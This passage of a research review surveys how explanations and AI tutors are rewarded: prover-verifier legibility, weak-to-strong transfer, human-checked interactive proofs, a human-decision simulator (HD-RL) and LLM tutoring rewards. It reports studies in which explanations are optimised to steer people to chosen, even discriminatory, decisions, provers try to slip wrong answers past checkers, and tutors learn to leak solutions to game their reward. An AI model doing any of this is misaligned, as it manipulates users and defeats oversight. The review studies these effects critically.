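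The game also handles the solver's mistakes poorly. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator had to keep those answers too. A useful translation would make the mistake easy to find, but the reward does little to encourage this. In the theoretical version, a more convincing translation always gets a higher reward, so when the solver is wrong, both translators try to get a wrong answer accepted, as stated in the proof.

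The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice penalises convincing translations of wrong answers, but it penalises unconvincing ones more. A translation that the verifier scores below average gets −2. One that scores above average loses a point for each standard deviation above the mean, which is at most about 1.7 points when four translations are compared. The translation of a wrong answer that gets the highest reward is therefore one that scores slightly above average, so the verifier has to catch the solver's mistakes without the translator's help.

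### Letting a weak model finish the reasoning

Legibility can also be measured without a game, by giving a weak model the beginning of a strong model's reasoning and asking it to finish. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, call the result *transfer utility*. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of problems that the weak models solve after reading the first $x$% of the reasoning. The main measure is the average

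$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x),\qquad X=\{2,4,\dots,100\}.$$

In a simplified example with four points, if weak models solve 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of problems after reading a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of one model's reasoning, its score is the average, 67.5%. If the figures for another model's reasoning are 20%, 20%, 20% and 95%, its score is about 39%, even though weak models solve slightly more problems after reading all of it. A second measure is how evenly the weak models' first correct answers are spread over the text. It is low if the reasoning gives the answer at the start or leaves a crucial step until the end.

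Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from law-school admission tests. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2, with 1 billion. To calculate transfer utility, they used only problems that all 12 models had solved. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
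|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12th |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd |

They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, or −0.37 after controlling for length. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks, because their confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 is too narrow for a sample of only 12 models, and the overall ranks they list for those models correlate at only about −0.17. A model can also do well on both measures, as Kimi-K2 does by ranking first for transfer utility and third for accuracy. The results do show that an accurate model may write reasoning that is hard for weaker models to use.

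Length could also explain the ranking, because models that write more tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). After Roytburg and colleagues statistically removed the effect of length, the ranking still resembled the original (a correlation of 0.73). They also checked for answer leakage by discarding every excerpt in which the correct answer had already appeared. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.84 on average, though some comparisons were as low as 0.61.

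The choice of weak reader made little difference. Rankings from Phi and Llama correlated at 0.90, and rankings from a somewhat stronger 7-billion-parameter model correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. This makes transfer utility a fairly reliable measure of what helps small models, but Roytburg and colleagues did not test it with people.

Continuing an argument is a different task from checking one, so the researchers also asked weak models to judge whether complete reasoning was correct. Some of it contained errors that a larger model had inserted and carried through to the final answer. In mathematics, transfer utility was closely related to *precision*, the share of reasoning flagged as wrong that was actually wrong. The correlation was 0.90 when Phi was the checker and the errors were inserted. On the logic questions, transfer utility was related to precision but not to how many of the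 errors the checker found.

On the science questions, no useful relationship remained after controlling for length. A verifier can redo a calculation using only the written solution, but it needs outside knowledge to notice a false claim about chemistry. Clear reasoning may therefore be little help to a verifier that lacks the relevant facts.

Across individual pieces of correct reasoning, the scores of two ordinary reward models had almost no correlation with transfer utility (between about −0.09 and 0.02). A third model, which scores each step of a mathematical argument, also showed almost no relationship. Developers who train with such scores therefore have no reason to expect more legible reasoning as a side effect. Roytburg and colleagues suggest adding legibility to the training reward, but they measured existing models and did not train any with such a reward.

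### When the checker makes mistakes

In the theory of interactive proofs, the verifier carries out every check perfectly, but people misread things and get tired. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what a person can guarantee despite such errors.

The main example is a conference organiser who has to decide whether a schedule from a language model is free of conflicts. She lists every requirement it must meet, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. She then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

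Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. If she is always fooled when she makes a mistake, a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar q=1-c(1-q).$$

After $n$ checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. If the model supplies what she needs with probability at least $a$, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least $(ac)^n$. Both bounds fall as $n$ grows, because each additional check may catch a false claim or mistakenly reject a true one. A review can therefore be too short or too long. In one of their examples, the organiser should accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, and any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both targets.

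Rare errors are much harder to find with random checks. Suppose a schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements. If she checks correctly 90% of the time, each random check has a 0.9% chance of finding the broken requirement. To cut the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, she needs more than 300 checks, and at that number the formula no longer guarantees a meaningful chance of accepting a good schedule. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the broken requirement 1% of the time, if her mistakes on the two passes are independent. Random checks are more useful when a false claim would fail a large share of them.

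The product of two large matrices is one such case. A quick random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with repeating the whole multiplication, assuming the same total effort:

| Review | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a right one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
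| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random tests meet the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. But the figures for human reliability are assumptions, and the full multiplication would also qualify if it were half as mentally demanding as assumed. The example shows that dividing a review into small checks can help in principle, but it doesn't show that this helps people in practice.

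The guarantee also requires $c$ to hold whatever the model writes, including accurate records in a confusing layout. People's average accuracy on ordinary explanations can't establish this. A better test would use a sneaky prover that tries to make people's checks go wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report simulations, without human participants, in which one model questions another before accepting or rejecting its answer. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair did better on the same exam, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 74% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones. The verifiers chose their own questions and did not follow the rules that the guarantees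 require, so the results show only that questioning a stronger model can fail when the verifier knows too little about the subject.

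## Rewards built from people's decisions

Student models and weak verifiers are cheap to run, but an explanation that helps them may not help a person. Scoring explanations by what people decide after reading them would address this, but an explainer in training keeps producing new explanations, and each one needs a score before training can continue. In their method, HD-RL, Shu and colleagues at Northwestern University collect human decisions once and fit a *human decision simulator* to them. This model predicts what people will decide after reading a given explanation, and it supplies the reward during training.

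### From Reddit posts to a reward

The task is to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. Shu and colleagues took 2,260 Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words. The posts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it was safe to assume that people had written them. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and then wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary. The researchers used 60% of the resulting 4,520 posts to collect human decisions, 25% to train the explainer and 15% for the final test. They kept each human post in the same part as its AI counterpart.

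The explanations are lists of two to six hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language like 'pumped' and 'nervous'", and never include a verdict. For the first stage, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a list for every post, and Shu and colleagues kept the two that differed most.

Over four months, 2,452 unpaid visitors to a public research website made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts. Each time, they saw a post with one list of hints, chose "human" or "AI", and then learned the correct answer. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but 41.2% of the AI ones, because they called most posts human.

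To build the simulator, Shu and colleagues had Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, read each post with its hints, and recorded the model's internal state as a list of 5,120 numbers. They trained five small networks to predict from those numbers the probability that a person would answer "AI", and the simulator averages the five predictions. They left Qwen unchanged because a model that size could easily have memorised 21,000 decisions.

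The explainer is another copy of Qwen 3.6. It writes eight lists of hints for each post in the second part, without being told who wrote the post. The simulator estimates $q$, the chance of a correct decision, for each list, and the list earns the logarithmic reward given earlier, $\max(1+\log q,\,-5)$. The floor of −5 applies only when $q$ is below about 0.25%, so it limits the effect of extreme predictions. The reward also falls by 0.001 for each token. A list 100 tokens longer than one with a $q$ of 60% therefore needs a $q$ of about 66% to earn the same reward.

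Three passes over 1,130 posts, with eight lists per post in each pass, produce about 27,000 lists. The volunteers made fewer decisions than that in four months, so people could not realistically have scored every list.

### How well the simulator predicts people

On posts kept out of its training, the simulator predicted decisions with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for a version that saw only the post. The difference matters because training compares hints for the same post, and a simulator that ignored the hints would give all eight lists the same score.

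Shu and colleagues compare the simulator's 71.0% accuracy with a ceiling of 72.9%, the accuracy of always predicting the majority answer for each combination of post and hints. But they calculated the ceiling from the same decisions that determined the majority, and each combination had only about four. With four decisions, the majority answer would match an average of 69% of them even if people had answered by tossing a coin. By the same arithmetic, if every combination had exactly four decisions, a ceiling of 72.9% would mean that no simulator could correctly predict more than about 67% of new decisions. The simulator's 71.0% is higher than that, perhaps because they scored it on one answer per combination. The comparison with the text-only version is better evidence, and shows that the simulator learned something about the effect of the hints, but not how much it missed.

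### The test with 693 people

For the final test, Shu and colleagues trained three other explainers from the same starting model. The first used the HD-RL method with synthetic decisions, made by Qwen 3.6 role-playing a human reader. The second wrote hints followed by its own verdict, and received a verifiable reward of +1 if the verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. The third learned from AI preferences, with Qwen 3.6 choosing the better of two lists of hints.

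They randomly assigned 693 people to hints from one of the four explainers and collected 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. The table gives people's accuracy, as estimated by a regression that adjusts for differences between participants and between posts:

| Source of the explainer's reward | All posts | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to human decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
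| Simulator fitted to synthetic decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correctness of the explainer's own verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| AI preference | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

HD-RL's overall lead over each of the others is statistically significant (p of about 0.001 or less), but most of it comes from the AI-written posts. On human-written posts alone, only the lead over AI preference is significant. These results are direct evidence that a reward fitted to some people's decisions can produce explanations that help other people decide, and that the source of the decisions matters.

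The synthetic decisions probably failed because Qwen was too good at the task. It was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same hints were right 51.3% of the time. Shu and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already recognise AI-written text, in which case its decisions would reveal little about which hints help someone who can't.

The AI judge had a different weakness. For AI-written posts, it still preferred hints that suggested a human author 83.6% of the time. Its poor result does not show that HD-RL would beat ordinary RLHF, because its reward used no human ratings. People might or might not have preferred the same misleading hints.

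A larger gap in the experiment is that nobody judged the posts without hints or with hints from the untrained model, so how much HD-RL's hints helped is unknown. They added about 14 points if people are right 50% of the time on their own, but only about 4 if people are right 60% of the time, in which case the other three explainers made people less accurate. The 51.3% from the first stage can't serve as the baseline, because those people also had hints, from other models and about other posts.

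Another limit is that GPT-5.4 wrote every AI post, including those in the final test, using a single prompt that told it to sound like a casual Reddit user and to avoid bullet points, emojis and lists of three. The explainer may have learned to point out the habits of one model expanding a summary, and those hints might be useless or misleading for another model's writing.

### Would a verdict have helped more?

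The explainer with the verifiable reward judged 85.7% of posts correctly. People who saw its verdict and always followed it would have been just as accurate, 22 points better than with HD-RL's hints. Someone who followed the verdict on a random 38% of posts and guessed on the rest would have been correct on about 64%, which matches HD-RL.

Shu and colleagues give several reasons for forbidding verdicts. A stated verdict can anchor people's judgement, so that they agree with it without thinking. Hints send readers back to the post to check whether a pattern is there, and short hints are less tiring than a long argument. The researchers also want people to make the final decision themselves.

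These are reasons to care about how people decide, but the reward depends only on whether they decide correctly. The ban therefore adds a separate goal, which makes sense if people have to catch the AI's mistakes or will later have to judge posts alone. The test did not measure whether they could do either. A group that saw only a verdict would have shown how much the ban reduces accuracy, and a few posts without hints at the end would have shown whether people had learned anything.

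### Hints that suggest the answer

The ban may also be weaker than it looks, because the wording of a hint can imply a verdict. One AI-written post described its supposed author as "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint about that phrase suggests a machine if readers are told to look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts, but a person if they are told to look for informal, emotive language.

Shu and colleagues measured this with two lists of words, one implying a human author (such as "typo" and "awkward") and one implying an AI (such as "polished" and "structured"). In the first stage, people correctly identified 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints focused on signs of AI, but only 37.3% when they focused on signs of a human. The researchers did not assign the two kinds of hint at random, so part of the gap could be because hints about AI tended to accompany posts that were easier to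 recognise.

The published examples suggest that HD-RL learned to choose its words this way. For an AI-written post about a student's final project, its hints included the phrases "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". All four key adjectives are on the list of terms that imply an AI. The other three explainers described the same post as emotionally vulnerable or authentic. For human-written posts, HD-RL's hints were about awkward grammar and imperfect wording.

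To earn its reward, then, the explainer has to form its own view of who wrote the post and choose words that lead readers to the same view. This could be a mild form of answer leakage, in which readers infer the answer from the adjectives and hardly look at the post. It could also be real help, since unusually balanced sentences may be good evidence of an AI author and readers may check for them. The experiment can't distinguish the two. Shu and colleagues tested a simulator that saw only the post but not one that saw only the hints. If a hints-only simulator predicted people's decisions nearly as well as the full one, that would strongly suggest that people were following the wording alone.

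### The same calculation with a different target

HD-RL leads readers towards the correct answer only because its reward uses that answer as the target. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) had already used nearly the same calculation with targets they chose themselves.

They collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: judging someone's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and spotting bias or toxicity in a piece of text. Participants saw an AI's recommendation along with scores that showed how much each feature or word had contributed to it. Li and Yin fitted a small neural network $H$ to these decisions, and it predicted people's choices with 65% to 79% accuracy, depending on the task. They then looked for new scores $e'$ that minimise

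$$-\log H(\hat y\mid x,y^m,e'),$$

where $x$ is the case, $y^m$ is the AI's recommendation and $\hat y$ is the decision they want people to make. If $\hat y$ is the correct answer and $e'$ is a list of hints, minimising this quantity is the same as maximising HD-RL's reward, apart from the floor and the penalties.

The search starts with random scores and doesn't use the AI's internal workings. The only constraint is that the scores must support the recommendation in total. The resulting "explanations" therefore contain no information about how the AI reached its recommendation.

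In one experiment, Li and Yin chose discriminatory targets, such as "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. They compared people who saw the altered scores with people who saw scores from LIME or SHAP, two standard methods. On the income and reoffending tasks, the altered scores significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives, such as wrong predictions that someone would reoffend. On the bias task, they widened the gap in false negatives. The effect on the toxicity task was only marginally significant.

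In another experiment, the target was the best available estimate of the right answer, which combined the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements. The altered scores now made people significantly more accurate on three of the four tasks. Accuracy did not clearly change on the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered scores about the same as the standard ones for transparency, usefulness and several other qualities, whichever target Li and Yin had used. An approval reward would therefore have differed little between explanations that made people more accurate and those that made them less fair. Li and Yin could target any decision, but the altered scores shifted only group averages and could not ensure that a particular person would choose the target.

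Shu and colleagues criticise this approach for steering people to a chosen response instead of clarifying the truth, and for failing to improve people's independent judgement. The first criticism also applies to HD-RL's reward, which depends only on the response. But HD-RL has the advantage that its explainer reads the post and can point to features that are really there. Shu and colleagues did not test independent judgement either, because everyone in their experiment had hints.

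### Asking people in every round

Developers can do without a simulator if they need only a few human judgements. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) looked for decision trees that people could follow easily. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of simple questions. The researchers first generated 500 sufficiently accurate trees for each dataset without human help, then tested one tree per round on people.

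The score was how quickly people could work out what the tree would output for a given case. After each round, a statistical model predicted the response time $\mu(M)$ for every untested tree $M$, with an uncertainty $\sigma(M)$. The next tree was the one with the lowest value of

$$\mu(M)-\kappa\,\sigma(M),$$

where $\kappa$, set to 1, controls how much weight uncertainty gets. This favours trees that look easy as well as trees about which little is known. Suppose one tree has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has a predicted time of 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 8. The second goes next, because 15 is lower than 18.

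The participants were machine-learning researchers, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. They answered eight questions about each tree over ten rounds. Response times tended to fall, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. The score measures a form of simulatability, not decision accuracy. Lage and colleagues note that developers could use another measure, such as how well people and the model make decisions together.

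The search selected trees with few branches and short paths for the mushroom data, and trees that used few features for the census data. A developer who had picked one of these definitions of simplicity in advance might have chosen the wrong tree for the other dataset. In simulations, Lage and colleagues also found that measuring the right quantity on a few cases could identify better models than measuring the wrong one precisely, which is a good reason to use human data even when there is little of it.

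Noise can still make the data useless. In a pilot study with paid online workers, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds per question with one tree and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds with another. The standard errors were 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, far too large to tell which tree was easier, and a full run with groups that size would have cost about $1,000. Later work has tried to reduce the number of human trials. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (Liao, 2025) first trains the search procedure on simulated users, though it designs virtual-reality keyboards rather than explanations.

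### Choosing what kind of help to show

A system that only chooses from a short menu can learn from recorded decisions without a simulator, because people can try every option in advance. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) learned which of four options to offer: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The explanations were fixed sentences, such as a statement that pilates supports flexibility.

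Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The researchers first gave 142 people help of randomly varying kinds and recorded their answers, both with help and on later questions without it. They used these records to train a policy with the reward

$$r=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda d,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and $d$ is 1 if they answer a later, unaided question on the same topic correctly. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 rewards only accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

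The policy distinguished 64 situations, based on the topic, whether the AI was right, what the person already knew, how well they had done so far and how much they enjoyed effortful thought. When accuracy is the only goal, training amounts to finding the kind of help that most often led to correct answers in each situation. The roughly 3,400 recorded decisions covered 256 combinations of situation and help, an average of only about 13 per combination.

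The policy trained for accuracy mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right, and often showed nothing when the AI was wrong. In a test with 316 people, participants gave more correct answers under this policy than when they were always shown both. In a second test with 964 people, the policy also did better than always showing an explanation alone and better than choosing the help at random. In each test, one group was more accurate than the AI alone. This group was people who enjoyed effortful thought in the first test (75% against the AI's 71%) and people who enjoyed it less in the second (77% against 73%).

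These gains depend on information that a real system wouldn't have. The policy's input included whether the AI was right, and since there were only two options, a system with that information could always recommend the correct one. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic and say they made it to keep the experiment simple. A real system would have to use its own uncertainty, and it would do worse whenever it was confidently wrong. The result shows that withholding bad advice helps people, but it provides little evidence of how often a system could detect that its advice is bad.

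The policy trained for learning was less successful. In the first test, people who were less inclined to enjoy effortful thought learned more from this policy than from the accuracy policy (p = 0.02), but no more than from always seeing a recommendation and an explanation. In the second test, the amount people learned did not differ significantly between policies trained for accuracy, learning or both. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people had too little practice, because the researchers had cut the questions with help from 21 to 15 to make room for more test questions. The explanations also gave facts about exercise without showing how to weigh one goal against another, which was the hard part of the task.

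People's impressions were again a poor guide. In the second test, those who enjoyed effortful thought felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, but their test scores did not differ significantly between the two.

Among people who enjoyed it less, those who always saw explanations without recommendations learned more than those who saw both (p = 0.04). They also followed the AI more often when it was wrong (p = 0.04). Buçinca and colleagues had predicted both results. They had seen signs in their first test that making people think harder could increase this kind of over-reliance, although researchers in the field had tended to assume it would reduce it. They suggest that some people think carefully about a misleading explanation and find it plausible, so the same help can teach them something useful for later while making the current decision worse.

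## Tutoring systems trained on learning gains

If an explanation can make someone's current decision worse and still teach them something useful, developers have to choose whether to reward the decision or the learning. A reward for learning would depend on the *learning gain*, which is how much more accurately people answer without help after a lesson than before it. People also improve through practice alone, so the fair comparison is with similar people who had no lesson or a different one.

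Two features make the test harder to pass from memory. A *delayed post-test* takes place days or weeks after the lesson, and *transfer items* are new questions that need the same skill. In an invented example, three groups of tenants judge whether a lease allows a dog. One group gets no help, another gets the AI's verdict, and the third gets an explanation of how to read pet clauses, without a verdict:

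| Help | This lease, with the help | Same lease a week later, alone | New lease a week later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct verdict | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| How to read pet clauses | 75% | 70% | 65% |

People given the verdict score higher even on a delayed test of the same lease, because a one-word answer is easy to remember. A test on a new lease is needed to show which group learned something.

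Scores like those in the last column are hard to train on. A person can learn something for the first time only once, so comparing eight explanations of the same item requires eight comparable learners. The score also arrives long after the tutor produces the sentences responsible for it. Researchers have therefore mostly trained tutors on substitutes, such as a simulated student's answers or an AI judge's rating of the teaching.

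### The older record

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to plan teaching since the 1960s. Their systems usually chose the next flashcard, worked example or problem from a fixed set rather than writing explanations. Of 36 studies up to 2019 that compared learned policies with simpler ways of ordering activities, 21 found that at least one learned policy was significantly better than every alternative tested, usually on a post-test or in the time learners needed.

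Learned policies did best with flashcards, where they beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies, often using psychological models of forgetting. They did worst at ordering topics that build on one another, where no study found a clear advantage. Studies of when to show a worked example and when to set a problem often compared learned policies only with a random order, which is easy to beat. These results are not encouraging for tutors that write their own explanations, because such tutors have far more options than a flashcard program, and there is no comparable theory of how each sentence affects what a student knows.

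Even a system that only chooses exercises needs a substitute for learning if nobody measures it. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses old records of learners' answers and rewards a correct answer by the difficulty of the item. If $x$ is the learner's ability, $a$ the item's difficulty and $a_{\min}$ the difficulty of the easiest item, the expected reward is

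$$(a-a_{\min})\,\sigma(x-a),$$

where $\sigma(x-a)$ is the chance of a correct answer. For a learner with ability 0 and an easiest item of −2, the expected reward is 0.73 for an item of difficulty −1, 1.00 for difficulty 0 and 0.81 for difficulty 1. The policy would choose the middle item, which this learner has a 50% chance of solving. The reward keeps learners working near the limit of their ability, but it doesn't measure whether that limit rises.

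### Rewarding the next correct answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a tutor on whether the student's next reply would be correct. At each point in a mathematics lesson, they collected possible tutor replies from human tutors and three language models. They gave each reply the score

$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r,$$

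where $y$ is the probability of a correct answer according to a student model called LLMKT, and $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, scaled to between 0 and 1. The rating covers accuracy, hints, encouragement and whether the tutor withholds the final answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the two parts count equally. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then learned to prefer the higher-scoring reply in pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

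The trained tutor raised the average predicted chance of a correct answer to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. Its teaching ratings nearly matched GPT-4o's (9.37 against 9.40 out of 10). Because LLMKT both made the predictions and supplied the training signal, the 65% figure mostly confirms that the training worked and isn't independent evidence that anyone would learn more.

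In one example, a student had to work out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o gave the profit on a half dozen and asked for the total, and LLMKT estimated a 59% chance of a correct answer. The trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2, which raised the estimate to 84%. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor raised these estimates mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. This may well be good teaching for a student who is stuck, but the reward rises whenever the next question gets easier, even if the student never becomes able to solve the original problem.

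No real learners took part. In the recorded lessons, crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. Two volunteers ranked the trained tutor's replies as the most likely to get a correct answer, but their rankings hardly agreed (correlation 0.06), so this is weak evidence. The paper acknowledges that the tutor still needs testing with real students and leaves tests after the lesson to future work.

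### Solving the same problem after the lesson

A tutor rewarded only for the next reply has little reason to plan a whole lesson. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, instead rewarded complete conversations of up to 16 turns. Their tutor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama 3.1 played the student on problems it could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. After each conversation, the student model tried the problem several times. The reward is

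$$r=r_{\text{sol}}-\lambda(1-r_{\text{ped}}),$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct attempts, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if AI judges accept the tutoring as helpful and free of leaks, and 0 if any judgement goes against it.

Suppose one tutor states the answer and the student model then succeeds 90% of the time, while another asks guiding questions and the student model succeeds 50% of the time. With no penalty for stating the answer, the first tutor's reward is 0.9 and the second's is 0.5. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the first tutor's reward to 0.4, so guiding questions become the better strategy. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the first tutor's reward is −0.6.

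On 500 held-out problems, the penalty had a large effect:

| Tutor | Gain in the student model's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, $\lambda=0.5$ | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, $\lambda=1$ | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
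| Trained, $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 removed most of this leakage and lowered success by only about 5 points. A different model judged leakage in the test, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the judge used in training. However, raising $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 1 increased leakage and slightly reduced the gain, so differences of a few points may be due to chance variation between training runs.

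The reward used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measures success on the same problem with the conversation still in view, although they say it mirrors long-term learning. The student model's weights never change, so it would retain nothing without the conversation. A tutor can also lead the student model to the answer in small steps without stating it, and the student model can then copy the result from its own working. The reward is therefore closer to decision accuracy with a rule against revealing the answer than to a learning gain. A better test would set a different problem that needs the same method but where the original answer doesn't help.

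### Scoring the teaching instead of the learning

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed simulated student in *PEARL*. For each mathematics problem, a language model lists the knowledge required, and fixed rules determine which parts depend on others. The simulator tracks which parts the student has mastered as the lesson goes on. It also gives each student five traits, including perseverance and attention, which affect whether the student attempts an answer, asks for help or goes off topic.

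The reward comes from an AI judge, which scores the finished lesson on accuracy, leakage, completeness, mental load, Socratic guidance, encouragement to reflect, adaptation to the student and emotional support. An unfinished lesson gets the lowest score on all eight. The reward could have been the growth in mastery, but what counted as growth would then have depended on the simulator's rules.

PEARL calculates a separate advantage for each aspect and averages them, so that the aspect with the widest spread of scores doesn't dominate. This is a drawback when some aspects matter more than others. Suppose one lesson scores 0.9 for avoiding leaks and 0.5 for emotional support, while another scores 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the raw scores favours the first lesson, 0.7 to 0.4. But if these are the only two lessons in the group, each gets an advantage of +1 on one aspect and −1 on the other, so they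 tie, and the second lesson's slightly better emotional support makes up for leaking far more.

Training raised the average score given by an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100. The largest gains were in encouraging reflection (37.0 to 82.6) and avoiding leaks (41.1 to 76.5), while Socratic guidance improved by only 4.2 points. Gemini 3 Flash, which was only prompted to teach in a Socratic way, scored 90.4. The scoring scheme is an approval reward, because no person or simulated student has to solve anything after the lesson.

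### Simulated students built from real records

A tutor trained on simulated students can only learn what works on them, so *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) builds its simulators from real people's records. It covers 60 people learning chess, English or mathematics. A base model first trains on many people's records, and a separate copy then trains on each person's. In chess, the base model trained on 100,000 records from 100 players, and each copy trained on another 1,000 from a single player.

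Each simulator is scored on two abilities. In chess, *fidelity* is how often the simulator chooses the move the real player made, and *responsiveness* is how often it switches to the recommended move after reading a tutor's comment on a mistake.

| Chess simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, told to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, which predicts moves by players of a given skill | 0.45 | 0.27 |

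GPT-5.4 followed advice fairly well but didn't make the player's mistakes. Maia2 matched more of the player's moves but can't take advice as input. StudentSim did better than either on both measures.

The fidelity score is well grounded because it compares the simulator with what a real person did, but the responsiveness score compares it with the correct move, regardless of what the real player would have done after the same comment. If real players followed a certain kind of advice 40% of the time, a perfect simulator of them would score 0.40, and one that always followed it would score 1. A language model also wrote the advice for chess and mathematics, so there was no record of how these people had reacted to it. A high responsiveness score therefore shows that StudentSim can follow advice, but not that it responds to advice as the real player would. Training a tutor on a simulator that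 follows advice too readily provides little information about which explanations fail with real people.

As a proof of concept, Yang and colleagues used StudentSim to supply the reward for training a chess tutor. Expert raters found this tutor more accurate, better at guiding and more personalised than either the same tutor before reinforcement learning or one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. This is some evidence that the better simulator provided a better reward. But the experts judged only the advice, and the study did not test whether learners played better after the lessons than before.

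### Tests with real learners

A tutoring system's gain with simulated students can disappear in a classroom. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose one of 20 teaching prompts based on the subject and topic. An AI evaluator scored each conversation on 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding. The overall score weighted each feature by how closely it correlated with people's labels of learning outcomes. With simulated students, the system scored 0.694, and the prompt that a Dutch tutoring platform already used scored 0.647.

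They then tested it on the platform with 359 high-school students, randomly assigned, in 656 conversations. On the same kind of score, the system got 0.565 and the existing prompt got 0.569. Students went on to do exercises after 19.1% of conversations with the system's preferred prompt and 19.6% with the existing one. When the system sampled among prompts, the figure was 28.1%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The only clear benefit was that longer conversations took about three fewer turns. The live system had much less training in simulation than the one in the first test, and it kept learning from real conversations, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the simulator. Going on to exercises also doesn't show that students learned from them.

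Few studies of LLM tutors measure learning directly. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 such studies published up to August 2026. Of these, 77 evaluated the teaching in some way beyond checking answers, 10 measured what people learned, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the studies that did not measure learning, such as papers about simulators, did not claim to show that anyone learned.

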